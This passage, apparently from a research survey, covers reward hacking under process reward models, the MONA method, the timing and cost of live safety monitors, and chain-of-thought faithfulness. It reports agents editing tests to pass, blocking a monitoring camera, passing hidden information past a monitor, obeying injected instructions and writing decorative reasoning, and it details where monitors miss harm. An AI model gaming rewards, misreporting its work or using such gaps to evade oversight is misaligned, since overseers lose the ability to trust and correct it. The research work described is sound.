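One solution from the training runs shows the problem with summing. It had three steps of general thinking about the problem, then six steps of working, some of them wrong. Summing gave the thinking steps totals of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, but gave every working step a negative total, including one that the PRM had scored at 0.90. Training on these totals teaches a model to think about problems instead of solving them. The minimum method lowered the credit for all nine steps, and lowered it most for the first wrong step.

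The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

| Reward | Average on five tests | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | |
| Correct final answers | 48.3% | Stable |
| Step scores, summed | About 30% at step 80 | Collapsed at step 25 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% | Reward hacking at step 270 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | Stable |

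Taking the minimum delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it, and Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, so it doesn't reflect the later failure. But training with step scores matched the accuracy of training on final answers in only about 30% as many training steps.

The combined reward's score of 53.3% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of its five-point lead over answer checks alone comes from one test of 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% and answer checks alone scored 60.0%. On the other two models, the combined reward led by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

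The researchers saw three kinds of failure:

- Thinking without solving. This came from summing the scores, as in the solution above.
- Writing a single step. One version of the method subtracted an average reward at every step, so answers with more steps lost more. The model learned to put everything into one enormous step, and the PRM was in effect judging whole solutions again. Calculating the average per token fixed this.
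- Writing no steps. The model answered "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM of this type reads from left to right, so it scores such a reply without knowing that nothing else follows. This is the failure that ended the runs using the minimum alone, and checking some final answers prevented it.

### Different labels, different exploits

Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to compare uPRM, their PRM trained without labels, with a supervised PRM that had the same base model and training solutions but learned from human labels. Both eventually failed as rewards for a general 7-billion-parameter model. With the supervised PRM, the model began giving empty or nearly empty answers around iteration 30. With uPRM, the failure was milder and came around iteration 100, when the model began writing one correct opening step and stopping. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it only split the equation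 into two cases, and uPRM scored that answer 0.99.

Two models specialised in mathematics trained with uPRM for all 532 iterations and showed no sign of hacking, but both collapsed when trained with the supervised PRM. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 47.3% on three tests after training with uPRM and 43.2% after training on final answers. Training on step scores alone may therefore avoid reward hacking, at least in runs of this length.

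To find out why the exploits differed, the researchers trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised learning, but on labels from uPRM. The policy stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote its complete solution as one long step. They conclude that the pattern of labels mostly determines which exploit a model finds, though they tested this on only one policy.

Their results also cast doubt on checking a tenth of the answers as a remedy. The checks did not reliably delay hacking, and in one case it began earlier with them than without. Both teams used the same learning rate and checked the same share of answers in these runs, so the PRMs may explain why their results differed.

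Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem extends well beyond these PRMs. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on PRM scores, and its reward passed 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. One of their two PRMs scored each solution by its worst step, and it also failed. They estimate that 43% of the reward gained from the other PRM came from style. However, the training problems came from a hard competition and the model could solve almost none of them, so it had little chance to earn reward by solving them correctly.

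Shihab and colleagues tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, before and after edits that left the answers unchanged. The PRMs had different weaknesses, and accuracy on ordinary solutions did not reliably predict robustness. A good score on a test such as ProcessBench is therefore not enough to show that a PRM is safe to train on.

### Limiting what step scores can do

A developer can keep step scores but use them only when the final check gives no guidance. If some attempts at a problem pass and others fail, *VeriGate* trains only on those results, so a padded wrong solution can never score higher than a correct one. It uses the PRM's step scores only when every attempt fails, because GRPO would otherwise provide no training signal.

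The table shows the effect of this gate on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six mathematics tests.

| How the PRM's scores enter training | On every problem | Only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |
| One score per solution, the product of its step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |

Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8%, and a corrected version called Dr. GRPO averaged 26.6%. The gate therefore mattered much more than the unit. Crediting steps separately added only about one point when the gate was in place, and it did worse than using outcomes alone when the gate was removed. The second result fits the findings of Cheng and colleagues, since *VeriGate* also credits each step with a sum of later scores.

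The gate still leaves the PRM with a lot of influence, because many problems have no passing attempt. The small model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH before training, and on 39.9% after one pass of ordinary GRPO. The gate also relies completely on the final check. If one billing attempt passes because the agent edited the test, training reinforces that attempt however badly the PRM scored the edit.

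Another approach uses the finest scores only as penalties. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained coding agents with rewards at three levels:

- The outcome is worth +1 or −1.
- Each stage of the work adds or subtracts 0.2 in a failed attempt and 0.5 in a successful one. These rewards apply only when all attempts at a task fail or at least 75% succeed.
- Each tool call normally scores 0, but scores −1 if it matches a list of pointless behaviours, such as repeating a command. A flagged call gets a total reward of −1 or less, even in a successful attempt.

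A well-executed stage scores −0.8 in a failed attempt, while any stage without flagged calls scores at least +0.5 in a successful one. An agent therefore can't make up for a failed attempt by getting a stage judged well executed. It also can't raise its score by adding tool calls, because no call adds to the score by itself.

The penalties were necessary because language models judge some of the stages, and the agent learned to satisfy these judges with actions that served no other purpose. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalties, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 49.4% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified instead of 56.0%. Repeated commands rose to 66.8% above the untrained model's level, whereas full training, which included the penalties, almost eliminated them.

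The edit in tool call 17 is neither empty nor repeated, so rules of this kind would not catch it.

### Plans that span several steps

The exploits so far change how many steps there are or what each one looks like. An agent can also exploit the reward through a combination of steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The billing agent's conduct fits this definition because its faulty repair fails a test unless the agent edits the expected total, and the edit is useless without a repair that passes the other tests.

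MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action aᵢ, in situation sᵢ, that maximises the current reward plus expected later ones:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a number up to 1 that can reduce the weight of later rewards. MONA removes the later rewards and maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

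Suppose that at call 17, investigating further would lead to passing tests 60% of the time, while editing the test would always do so. Ordinary training favours the edit, which has an expected reward of 1.0 against 0.6 for investigating. Under MONA, an overseer might forecast 0.6 for investigating and 0.1 for the edit, since a billing repair gives no obvious reason to change the test's expected total. The tests that pass later add nothing to the edit's reward. The overseer only has to see no good reason for the edit, even if it doesn't recognise the edit as cheating.

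MONA offers no protection if the overseer misjudges an individual action. An overseer who believed that customers owe the full new price would approve the edit. The agent also has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend combining MONA with better methods for judging individual steps.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. The third was a small grid world with longer episodes.

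| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes tests for a programming task, then code that has to pass them | Wrote correct but trivial tests; high measured reward, poor code on held-out tests | Lower measured reward, better code on held-out tests |
| The agent rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten version | Passed on the nationality without alerting a monitor, and scored higher than is possible without it | About the best score possible without the nationality |
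| The agent should push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that then ends the episode | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score did not change, so only the ordinarily trained agent was using the nationality.

Both methods received the same rewards for the same steps in the two language-model tasks, but they differed in how far ahead they counted rewards when training each step. Step labels therefore don't prevent multi-step hacking by themselves, because ordinary training can still reward an early step for what it makes possible later. However, these environments were deliberately simple, and two-step episodes are much shorter than a repair with 40 tool calls.

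### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection disappears if the approval is based on results. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model decided on each rewritten application, and the quality of its decision was used as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy, even though training still optimised only one step at a time.

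MONA therefore rules out some of the step labels that are easiest to produce, such as those Math-Shepherd gets from sampled continuations. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such methods because a step can earn approval by setting up an exploit that the continuations complete. A developer who wants MONA's protection needs judgements based on a step's expected results, made without observing what actually follows.

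The safest and most restrictive option the paper describes is for overseers to approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option is to predict how useful an action would be if the agent continued, which the paper suggests will often be the right choice. At the other extreme, overseers run the whole episode and reward its result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

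*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to explore this range in the grid world. In the original project's published data, reward hacking occurred in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA. Heath relied on these data and did not repeat the full training runs. Heath then replaced the exact forecasts with learned classifiers. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact forecasts.

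The absence of hacking in that run is weak evidence, because the run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original work. Heath attributes most of the failures to too little training. The learned approval also included a classifier that predicted hacking, so somebody had to know the exploit in advance. That gives up MONA's main attraction, that it can work when nobody has noticed the problem.

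### The cost in capability and the length of a step

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that an overseer would probably not have approved, because it looked like a blunder even to experts. In the programming task, MONA produced better code despite earning less reward, but when the final check is accurate, as it is in Go, lower reward means worse performance.

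The researchers did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems and advised more monitoring first. They expect it to matter once developers can no longer count on detecting or correcting reward hacking. The Alignment Forum reply to Ought predicts a very large loss of capability in those same later systems.

The researchers advise starting from natural boundaries when choosing step length, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request. A step should be short enough for an overseer to judge accurately, and safely shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. For the billing agent, this favours tool calls over subgoals. If the overseer judged the code repair as one unit, that unit would include both the faulty code and the edited test, and MONA would no longer separate them. The researchers don't know how short a step would have to be for much more capable systems.

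Training can also use a horizon of a few steps as a compromise. In the grid world, a longer horizon made up for inaccurate forecasts but also made reward hacking more likely.

### Whether final checks are safer

The experiments with PRMs give some support to DeepSeek's objection that step scores lead to reward hacking, although uPRM's completed runs suggest that it isn't inevitable. Models also exploit final checks. In the programming task, the agent wrote the tests that later judged its code, and ordinary training taught it to make them easy to pass.

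Cheng and colleagues saw a check of final answers fail even though the correct answers were known. In one run that combined answer checks with doubled step rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions at training step 361, and the checker accepted them as correct. Training collapsed by step 365. Detecting such solutions and giving them no reward hardly helped, because the model found kinds of repetition that the detector missed. The doubled step rewards may have contributed to the failure, so this run doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

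It can be harder to notice when a model exploits the final check than when it exploits a PRM. When a model learns to give empty answers, its PRM score rises while its accuracy falls, and a developer who tracks both will see the problem quickly. When a model exploits the final check, its measured success rate rises, and in the programming task only held-out tests showed that the code had not improved to match.

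A judge that wasn't used in training can expose either kind of exploitation. In *VeriGate*'s experiments, a model rewarded with the product of its step scores averaged 0.51 under the process reward model (PRM) that trained it and 0.03 under a different PRM. The gated version averaged 0.20 under the training PRM and 0.14 under the other.

Outcome rewards are therefore safer when the agent can't influence the check and the check measures what the developer wants. Comparing the agent's answer with a known number usually meets both conditions, and so does running the original billing tests on a clean copy of the project. If the agent can edit the folder containing the tests, they give little protection, and step scores from a judge who knows the company's prices could be safer.

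## Whether live monitors catch harm spread over many steps in time

A live monitor has to judge an episode before it ends. If it looks only at the latest action, it may lack the evidence that makes the action suspicious, but if it waits for the whole episode, the harm may already have happened. If the billing agent sends out new invoices at tool call 25, a useful alarm has to come after the edit at call 17 and before the invoices go out.

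A monitor can avoid part of this dilemma by rereading everything so far each time the agent acts, so it has the earlier context while there is still time to intervene. But in the billing repair it makes 40 judgements instead of one, and each could be a false alarm.

### How false alarms add up

If each check on a harmless episode has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

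1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate p of 1% per check and 40 checks, the monitor would flag 33% of good repairs. To flag only 3% of them, the operator would need to lower p to about 0.08%, which is 13 times stricter. Even at that rate, the monitor would raise at least one false alarm in 26% of longer harmless episodes with 400 calls.

In practice, false alarms are not independent. One odd but legitimate project may set off the monitor repeatedly, so the same number of false alarms falls on fewer episodes. In the extreme case, where a false alarm on one check means a false alarm on every check in that episode, a rate of 1% per check is also 1% per episode. An operator therefore can't calculate the rate per episode from the rate per check alone, and has to measure it on complete episodes of realistic length.

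A stricter threshold also misses more harm. *Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) tested monitors on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. At a false-positive rate of 3%, a monitor that scored complete episodes caught 97% of those in which the agent carried out a hidden harmful task. A monitor that scored each step before the agent took it caught 71%, but it had to flag the episode before the agent completed the harmful task.

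### A benchmark that times the first flag

The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests whether a monitor raises its first flag at the right time. It contains about 6,200 records of conversations between a user, an agent and the agent's tools:

- 1,165 episodes consist of a series of requests. In 582 of them the requests look harmless one by one but add up to something harmful. Another 582 harmful episodes form a harder version of the same test.
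- 2,828 episodes contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider has planted in material the agent reads, such as an email. The agent carries out the instruction in about two thirds of them and ignores it in the rest.
- 1,644 episodes begin like one of the harmful ones, but the agent refuses partway through.

In each harmful episode, the harm window runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message record, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and mails out the stolen data at message 68. A monitor's first flag counts as timely from message 25 through message 68, early before that, and late afterward.

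Writing t* for the position of the first flag, the monitor's task is to maximise

P(E ≤ t* ≤ X | harmful episode)

while raising any flag at all in at most 10% of harmless episodes. The table gives results for four monitors, all run on the same model, Gemma 4 26B. The columns headed "in window" give the share of harmful episodes in which the first flag was timely.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Divided harm: recall | Divided harm: in window | Injections: recall | Injections: in window |
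|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Everything so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.17 | No usable setting | |
| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 0.94 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Quotations that another model picks from everything so far | The quoted passages | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

When harm is divided across many steps, reading everything so far clearly helps a monitor recognise a bad episode, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor flags it at the right time. The monitor with the highest recall placed only 17% of its first flags in the window, about half as many as the monitor that read one message at a time. The best of the four placed 50% there, and even that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold on the same episodes they scored. When they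 chose thresholds on separate episodes, Gemma's in-window scores fell by about 0.12 on average.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. In a sample of 21, Pramod and colleagues found that the flags often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had appeared. Other flags were only slightly early. The monitor that rates overall intent also scores the user's messages, so it often flagged a request one message before the agent agreed to carry it out. Accepting flags up to four messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 0.14 to 0.27.

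The benchmark gives an early flag no credit, on the grounds that an operator either can't act on it or will act wrongly. This seems too strict for a system that blocks automatically. If the episode is heading for harm, stopping it early also prevents the harm, and the 10% limit on flagging harmless episodes already rules out monitors that flag everything. The rule makes more sense when flags go to people, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong yet may clear the episode and take the next alarm less seriously.

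On this test, monitors with the full context are rarely too late, but they are poor at telling when preparation turns into harm. This problem is related to the low scores for locating faulty steps. Some of the error may come from the labels, since language models decided where each window opens. Two different models labelled the same 40 episodes and chose exactly the same message as the start of the window in 67.5% of them.

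The episodes are also artificial. Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' new messages and simulated the tools. Nobody in the benchmark adapts to the monitor, so results against a determined attacker could be much worse.

### Why judging the action transfers to injected instructions

The monitor that rates overall intent did well on divided harm, with an AUC of 0.96, but little better than random guessing on injections, with an AUC of 0.52. AUC is the probability that a harmful episode gets a higher score than a harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Even at its strictest setting, the monitor flagged 63% of the harmless episodes.

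This is because every episode in the injection set contains a planted instruction, and the harmful episodes are the ones in which the agent obeyed it. Suppose a line in the billing log tells the agent to email the customer list to an outside address. A monitor that rates the content of the conversation reads the same alarming line whether the agent sends the list or ignores the instruction and repairs the code, while a monitor that rates the agent's action judges the sending or the repair. With the same context, the action monitor reached an AUC of 0.985 on injections and lost only 0.008 on divided harm.

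The context still matters. Sending an email is ordinary for an agent, and only the user's request shows that nobody asked for this one. That probably explains why the monitor that judged the action from the current message alone had a recall of 0.82, compared with nearly 1.00 for the monitor that read everything. The approach that transfers best is to give the monitor the full context but have it label only the current action.

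Rating the action has its own weakness. When the agent refused at the first harmful point, monitors of this kind still flagged 28% to 48% of episodes on most of the models tested, far above the 10% limit. The monitor that rates overall intent gave the refusal itself high scores, 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10, on all but one model. In a real product, each of these flags would interrupt a conversation where the agent had already refused to do the harm.

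### How early a monitor could know

An early warning can be accurate only if something early in the episode settles what the agent will do. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how often this is true for injections. They replayed an episode up to the moment when the agent first read a planted instruction, then let the agent continue several times from that point. They did this for many such situations s and calculated

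V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ)

where p(s) is the share of continuations from situation s in which the agent obeys, and ȳ is the share over all situations. If half the situations always lead to obedience and the other half never do, V is 1, and a perfect monitor could know the result as soon as the agent had read the instruction. If every situation is a coin toss, V is 0 and no monitor could.

For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that acted without written reasoning, V was 0.91. When the model reasoned first, V fell to 0.62, so a substantial part of the decision was made during the reasoning. On a set of banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled about a third of what was still undecided, and the first 70% settled about three fifths. Even a very good monitor therefore can't fully predict what the model will do at the moment it reads the instruction. But waiting is also risky. Without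 written reasoning, in 29% of the banking episodes where the agent obeyed the instruction, it acted in the same step in which it read it, so only a gate in front of the tool call could stop it.

In all 15 comparisons, monitors built on cheaper models performed significantly worse than the information in the reasoning allowed, while those built on stronger models did so in 3 of 18. Jia and colleagues also tried a lookahead monitor, which has the agent continue four times from the current point and judges the tool calls it would make. With GPT-5 as the judge, this monitor never fell significantly short, but each check requires four extra continuations.

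Ordinary failures give even less warning. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn in a failed episode was to the failure. Across five sets of dialogues and agent tasks, the models rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the episode. For agents that used software tools, it came 63% of the way through. In a repair of 40 tool calls, that is call 25, when the billing agent sends the invoices.

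### Designs between the action and the episode

Several designs try to keep the context of a long episode without asking one judge to weigh all of it at every action.

In the last monitor in the benchmark table, one model picks out relevant quotations and another scores them. It had the best timing on divided harm, but it did slightly worse than the single-model version on injections and needs two model calls for every message the agent writes. What the first model passes to the second seems to matter. Pramod and colleagues built another two-part monitor, in which the scoring model received a summary instead of quotations. It gave about a quarter of harmless episodes the highest possible score, so no threshold could meet the 10% limit. The researchers traced most of the problem to the summaries, which had primed the scoring model to give high scores. They also cite a study by Hills, Caspary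 and Stickland of an agent that spread a covert task over several code changes. Monitors that were shown more history still missed the task, but a monitor that tracked suspicion as it built up caught it.

Another approach learns a running risk score from labels on whole episodes. The auditing method in *TRACES* has a separate language model read the agent's episode, and a small network turns that model's internal activity after each step into

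qₜ = P(the episode ends up unsafe | steps 1 to t)

The individual steps are not labelled. In safe episodes, training pushes the score down at every point. In unsafe episodes, it pushes the score up weakly at first and more strongly later, and it penalises the network if an early point scores higher than a late one. The table shows results on ATBench, a set of agent episodes, about half of them unsafe. The ranking column shows how well the scores separate safe from unsafe episodes before they end, where 50 is chance.

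| Monitor | Ranking of unfinished episodes | Unsafe episodes flagged before the end | Accuracy on finished episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, the best earlier method at ranking | 62.9 | 54.5% | 82.5% |
| TRACES with a 4-billion-parameter reader | 82.2 | 47.5% | 83.0% |
| TRACES with an 8-billion-parameter reader | 77.9 | 41.4% | 85.5% |
| The same, but every point gets the episode's label | 74.2 | 86.9% | 80.5% |

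The ranking is much better than before, but more than half of the unsafe episodes still ended without a warning. Across the paper's four benchmarks, 32% to 62% of unsafe episodes were flagged before they ended. The measure doesn't check whether those flags came before the harm.

In the last row, training spreads one verdict evenly over an episode, much as GRPO spreads one reward over every token. The monitor learns to treat the harmless opening of an unsafe episode as unsafe. It then warns early in 87% of unsafe episodes, but only 57% of its early alerts are right, which is little better than flagging episodes at random. With the gradual training, 76% are right.

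Baidya and colleagues also train on results alone. Their system combines an ordinary forecast of failure with the strongest evidence it has found so far. The operator sets how much accuracy to give up for an earlier alert. Adding the evidence raised the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer-support conversations, but only from 74.8% to 76.8% on tool-using agents.

Triage runs a check that uses little compute on every action and a more careful check on the few that look suspicious. Suppose the first check flags 95% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and the second confirms 90% of the flagged harmful actions and 1% of the flagged harmless ones. Together they catch 86% of harmful actions and wrongly stop 0.1% of harmless ones. If each episode has 40 actions and the checks are independent, about 4% of harmless episodes have a false alarm, and the second check examines about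 four actions per episode instead of 40. However, it does not examine the harmful actions that the first check misses.

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested a system of this kind on agents that sometimes act without authorisation. Its low-compute check is a readout, a simple probe of the agent's internal activity just before it writes a tool call. They trained the readout to tell an unauthorised action from the same action in a version of the task where it was allowed. On new tasks, it flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorised actions.

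Stopping a single action usually only delayed the violation. When the readout flagged a turn, the system adjusted the agent's internal activity and had it rewrite the turn. With Gemma 4, this cut violations at that turn from 41% to 5.5%. But 70% of the prevented violations happened within the next six turns anyway, because the conversation still contained everything that had led the agent to the action.

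Checking every action worked better. It reduced the share of Gemma episodes with a violation from 68% to 15%, though repeated false alarms lowered the completion of authorised work from 100% to 94%. The researchers then had the system rewrite the turn only at the first flag and ask an approver about each later one. Violations fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent completed all its authorised work. The approver was simulated and applied the task's own permission rule, so a real one would probably make more mistakes. The same method was less effective with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, where violations fell only from 78% to 60%.

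### What each check costs

The price of a language-model monitor depends on how much it reads and writes at each check. Pramod and colleagues express the cost of monitoring an episode as

cost = a · Σ (tokens read) + b · N · Σ (tokens written)

where a and b are the prices per token, N is the number of samples the monitor averages for each score, and the sums run over all the checks. For a monitor that rereads the history every time, the first sum grows roughly with the square of the episode's length. Asking the monitor to reason step by step multiplies what it writes by ten to a hundred.

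A readout of the agent's internal activity adds almost no overhead by comparison. Fayyazi and colleagues measured both kinds of check on the same actions. The last column covers the 40 tool calls of the billing repair.

| Check | Computation, compared with the agent's own turn | Time per action | Time for 40 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout of internal activity | About a hundred-millionth | 0.03 to 0.1 seconds | 1 to 4 seconds |
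| Language model reading the agent's reasoning | 4 to 64 times as much | 33 seconds | 22 minutes |

The monitor cost nearly the same for all four agents, so the range from 4 to 64 mostly reflects how cheap the smaller agents were to run. The same monitor would add proportionally much less to the cost of a very large agent. The overhead also falls when cheap classifiers select what the expensive investigators read, as in OpenAI's layered monitoring.

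Once the agent had written out its plan, a language model reading the text could tell violations from other actions about as well as the readout could, so the readout's advantage is that it costs less to run. The readout needs access to the agent's internals, which a company that rents a model from a developer usually doesn't have. The researchers did not test it on agents trained to hide their intentions from it.

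Small monitors that read only text are an alternative for such companies. Baidya and colleagues' system cost 1,103 to 3,749 times less per decision than asking GPT-5.2 and answered 31 to 106 times faster. Shrinking a general-purpose monitor is riskier. In the misuse benchmark, a 2-billion-parameter model still had an AUC of at least 0.90 on divided harm when it read the whole conversation. But on injections, the AUC of the version that rates actions fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion.

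### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

Neither company relies on a single unit. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code checks tool calls before they run, and its constitutional classifiers score text as it appears. Both companies also use monitors to read the transcripts of their internal agents after the agents have acted, and people examine what the monitors flag. This later review can limit the damage from an incident or reveal a pattern, but it can't prevent the first harmful action.

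OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with four automated layers: probes on the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. People respond to the cases that remain. The layers work as triage, starting from the token and widening to the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and monitoring of internal use separately, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

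When OpenAI's whole-trajectory monitor pauses a long-running session, the user inspects the work and may let it continue if the alarm was false. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

That is encouraging, but the company gave no recall or false-alarm rate, and the model did not always attempt the same thing in the replay. One command the monitor missed would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out and did no harm. Judging misses by the harm that resulted may therefore understate the danger. OpenAI also described the first version as deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt users less, which suggests that false alarms were a real problem.

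### What field data would settle

The published tests disagree about whether monitors catch harm in time partly because they define "in time" differently. It can mean before the harmful task is complete, inside a harm window, or before the episode ends. Developers could resolve much of this disagreement with records they already have. They could run several monitors silently on the same real episodes, with one judging each action alone, one judging each action with the full history, and one reading the finished episode. For every confirmed incident, they would report when the agent first committed to the harm, when each monitor first raised a flag, and when the harm became irreversible.

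If the monitor that judges each action alone caught most incidents in time, the extra work of rereading the history would be hard to justify. If only the monitors with the full history caught most incidents in time, gates that see a single action would offer little protection against gradual harm. If many incidents were detected only in the finished record, developers would have to slow agents down before irreversible actions or make more actions reversible.

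Early flags need a separate test. Reviewers could see only the steps up to the monitor's flag and decide whether to stop the episode. If they usually stopped the harmful episodes and let the harmless ones continue, early flags should count in a monitor's favor, which they don't in the misuse benchmark. Developers would also need to report false alarms per episode, grouped by episode length. Finally, they would need to report the share of planted attacks that reached a human reviewer, because a later filter can discard an episode that an earlier monitor flagged correctly.

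## Whether the unit affects how faithful stated reasoning is

Many monitors read what an agent writes about its reasons, and PRMs read little else. Their verdicts are useful only if that writing is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer or action. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with validity, which means that each step is correct and follows from what came before. The billing agent could have either without the other:

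| What produces the total | What the agent writes | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It charges half a month on each plan | The same calculation, ending in $45 | Yes | Yes |
| It copies $45 from the test file | A correct half-month calculation | Yes | No |
| It believes the new plan's full price applies | That belief, and a total of $60 | No | Yes |
| It wants the test to pass | That the company has raised its prices | No | No |

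A good judge of correctness would approve a correct answer that the agent copied and reject an honest mistake, even though someone studying why the agent acted as it did would learn more from the mistake.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) measured faithfulness separately from accuracy. They gave 12 open-weight reasoning models questions, each with the start of a line of reasoning that contained a subtle mistake pointing to a wrong answer. An output counted as faithful only if the model changed its reasoning or answer in response to the mistake and explained any switch in position. A model could therefore pass by following the mistake to the wrong answer, but would fail if it returned to the right answer without explaining why. About half of the outputs failed. Once the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks, accuracy and faithfulness were almost unrelated.

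### Deleting part of the reasoning

A transcript can show that the reasoning contains enough information to determine the answer, but not that the model relied on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that testing this requires an intervention. The usual one is a deletion test, in which researchers remove or alter part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that larger, more capable models were less faithful on most tasks.

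For a solution with n steps, let y be the answer with all the steps present and y₋ᵢ the answer without step i. The share of steps that matter individually is

necessity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[y₋ᵢ ≠ y]

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran this test on 16 models, removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of 486 medical questions correctly, writing about six sentences of reasoning for each. Removing a sentence changed its answer only 1.7% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a sentence changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write largely decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the answer depend on the steps.

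Neither end of that range is convincing. Claude still had the question and all its other sentences, so it could often work out the missing one. The researchers reply that a necessity of 0.1%, GPT-5.4's figure for judging reviews, would require about 1,000 independent routes to the answer. But two complete routes would be enough, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

The o4-mini result has a different problem. When the model saw a review and just one sentence of its earlier reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. The verdict could only be positive or negative, so guessing would have matched it about half the time. Missing or misread answers seem a more likely explanation than every sentence of the reasoning being essential. Basu and Chakraborty found such a fault in a news task, where correcting the program that read Claude's answers reduced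 the model's necessity score from 73% to 3.5%.

### The size of the part removed

Small deletions have little effect when the reasoning repeats information. Suppose the billing agent writes that half a month on the old plan costs $15, and later that $15 plus $30 makes $45. Deleting either sentence leaves the $15 in the other, but deleting both might change the total.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of individual steps in four models' solutions could be left out without changing a separate judge model's answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) likewise reports that changing a single step rarely mattered, and attributes this to models recovering the answer from the other steps.

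According to *Thought Branches* (2025), when a sentence is deleted from a model's reasoning and the model continues from there, it often writes the same idea again later. The paper therefore also measures a sentence's influence by keeping its content out of the rest of the text.

Removing larger parts of the reasoning can change a model's answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept only the beginning of each model's reasoning and asked for an answer. Keeping the first three quarters barely reduced accuracy, but with only the first quarter, the models lost slightly more than half of their originally correct answers. A model can therefore depend on its reasoning as a whole even if no single sentence seems to matter.

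In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of grade-school mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without, yet removing a sentence of that reasoning changed only 1.4% of its answers. This looks like an even clearer case, but the model may often have failed to give a readable answer without reasoning, since it also scored 3% on the two-way review task, far below chance.

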